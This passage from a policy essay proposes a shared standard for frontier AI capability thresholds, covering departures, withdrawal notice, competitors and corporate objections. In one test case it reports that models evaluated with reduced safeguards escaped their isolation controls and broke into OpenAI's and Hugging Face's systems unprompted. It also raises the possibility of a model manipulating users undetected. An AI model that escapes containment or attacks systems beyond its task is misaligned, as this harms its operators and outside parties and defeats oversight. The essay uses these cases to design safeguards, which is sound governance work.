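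A company can act much faster than an outside assessor. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to a few days of test results for a model called Astra. OpenAI concluded one night that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, and announced this the next day. By then it had paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold.

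The clause would have let OpenAI do all of this, because executives could raise a level on their own and would need an outside assessor only to settle on a lower one. A company with a financial reason to prefer a low result could no longer declare one alone, but it could still respond quickly to bad news.

#### Departures

Companies sometimes have good reasons to break their own rules. For example, a safeguard might block researchers working on a vaccine during an outbreak. A company would probably ignore or delete a clause that allowed no exceptions.

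Some policies already allow unannounced exceptions. Google can accept a model whose security is below the recommended level if it "otherwise" assesses that the security is adequate. Part 4 would allow the same decision but require the board to make it and publish the reasons. Anthropic's board and the Trust must already both approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks other developers are creating anyway.

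Since the 1990s, a similar rule has required British listed companies to follow a code of corporate governance or explain why they have not. Some of their explanations are too vague to be useful. The 90-day limit, the single renewal and the requirement to name alternative safeguards make it harder for a company to rely on a vague explanation indefinitely. The company may have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could give them to a regulator or the assessor.

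#### Abilities not on the list

For a danger that is not on the list, Part 5 applies the safeguards of whichever listed level threatens similar harm. Without it, a company might treat the list as complete and argue that it has no duty concerning anything else. The company must judge in the first hours which harms are similar, and an assessor can check that judgement later. Part 5 would also help with the EU code if a model reached the top of the scale, since the company would already have a procedure for dangers beyond it.

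#### New editions and withdrawal

Under Part 6, a looser edition does not take effect until someone independent has examined it. But it also lets a company stay on an old edition that has become too lenient, if the company explains why. A stricter version of Part 6 would apply every new edition automatically, but few boards would sign it.

Part 7 would change current practice the most, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to give the public advance notice of changes. Without Part 7, a company could drop the standard a week before releasing a model that had reached Level 3. The notice requirement also applies to changes to Part 7 itself, so the company could not cut the notice period to one day and then withdraw.

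California's attorney general could argue that a company that withdrew before its notice period ended had failed to comply with its framework. The company could reply that the law allows it to modify the framework at any time if it publishes its reasons. The first argument seems stronger, because the notice period was still part of the framework when the company withdrew, but a court would have to decide.

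### Three tests of the clause

#### A new edition loosens a level

Suppose the first edition places a model in Biology Level 2 if it at least doubles novices' success rate on the agreed tasks. A company's model raises the rate from 4% to 10%, a factor of 2.5, so the company applies the Annex A safeguards. On 1 March 2028 the committee publishes a second edition that raises the threshold to a factor of 3.

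Nothing changes that day, because the clause names the first edition. The company adopts the second edition on 30 May, the last day allowed. The model would now fall below Level 2, but the company keeps the safeguards in place while reviewers examine the change. If they accept it on 1 September, the company can remove the safeguards then, six months after publication. If they never decide, the company can ask its board for a temporary departure and explain its reasons publicly.

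A company that had promised to follow "the current edition" could have removed the safeguards on 1 March without changing the text of its policy. The clause passes this test, although a company using it would pay for six months of safeguards that the committee no longer thought necessary.

#### A competitor does not adopt the standard

If Company A adopts the clause and Company B, which has not adopted it, releases an equally capable model with almost no safeguards, Company A can fairly argue that its own safeguards achieve less than before.

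A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much less. Suppose that 60 people would try to use Company A's model to make a weapon, and that its safeguards stop 54 of them. If Company B had comparable safeguards, most of the 54 would be stopped there too. But if Company B's model has no safeguards and 80% of the 54 can switch to it, about 43 do so, and Company A's safeguards prevent only about 11 attempts. This suggests that a careless competitor can remove most, but not all, of a safeguard's benefit.

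Each of the three leading developers makes some allowance for what its competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Google considers the weaker safeguards on other companies' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic makes some of its strongest commitments depend on competitors. For example, if it cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay development when it has a clear lead or when all its leading rivals can show this.

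Under the clause, Company A's model stays at the same level, because the level depends on a fixed baseline, not on what competitors sell. The board can allow weaker safeguards for up to 180 days, including the one renewal, and must name Company B's model as the reason. After that, Company A must restore the safeguards, withdraw the model, or give notice that it is weakening the clause.

That result is demanding enough that some companies would refuse to sign. They could ask for a longer departure when an independent assessor has confirmed that a competitor's model is at the same level and lacks comparable safeguards. The assessor could often check this by buying access to the model or downloading it. A common scale would help, because each company now measures its rivals by its own definitions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor commitments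 apply. Published levels would supply some of that information, at least for models already on sale.

#### A model shows a dangerous ability nobody listed

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a realistic case. In an evaluation, OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full cyber abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of the model host Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

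A list of cyber capabilities might have included breaking into a defended network but could easily have left out escaping from a test environment. A company citing that list could have correctly said that a model that escaped had not reached any new level. Under part 5, the company would have to find the listed level that threatens comparable harm and apply that level's safeguards immediately. If the closest level was an autonomous network attack, the company would isolate the model and monitor its actions, then report the ability to the maintainers within two weeks. The maintainers could add a test to the register before another company's model did the same thing.

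The clause works less well if the company does not notice the ability, or notices and says nothing. A break-in at another company is hard to hide, but a model that had become good at manipulating its users might go unnoticed for months. Reports from staff and outside researchers would help, so under part 5 the company should investigate any credible report as well as its own findings. Even then, part 5 relies on the company's honesty more than any other part of the clause does.

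### Why companies might keep their own thresholds

Companies worry that a standard would be too rigid. Anthropic used to list the controls required at each future level of capability, but found the lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of its models. In 2024 it had already stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Microsoft similarly says it defines its thresholds in words instead of numbers because understanding of the risks is still developing.

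The clause answers much of this objection because it leaves the safeguards to the company and the tests to a register. It can also work alongside Anthropic's method, since the standard would determine when a company has to make a strong argument for safety and the company would decide how. Anthropic suggests that standards organisations and auditors might review such arguments in the short term, and thinks that third parties should eventually govern all the leading developers.

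A harder objection is that companies are still discovering what some thresholds should mean. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research again, after someone asked whether a model would cross it if progress were steady overall but would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold was meant to capture runaway acceleration, and acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company is right to keep its own wording for a threshold like this one. It could still adopt the standard's level for biological help to novices now and add other levels when they are ready.

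Companies also fear that binding themselves will put them at a disadvantage if their competitors don't do the same. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to build a better model. But most of this burden comes from safeguards, which the standard would not specify. Classifying a model costs much less, and a company could start by publishing its model's level under part 1 before committing to the rest.

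The companies themselves propose common rules as a response to competition. Google believes its recommended security levels will be of limited use to society unless the whole field applies them. OpenAI supports "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it has also called for successive limits at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, without specifying the exact thresholds. It would be inconsistent for a company to call for such limits and insist on defining them alone.

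Lawyers may still prefer vague wording, because a precise promise is easier to break. Part 4 gives the company some protection, because a company that follows the departure procedure is complying with its framework even when it does not apply the usual safeguards. With a vague threshold, the company has no such procedure, and after an accident it would have to persuade a court that its model's help was never "significant".
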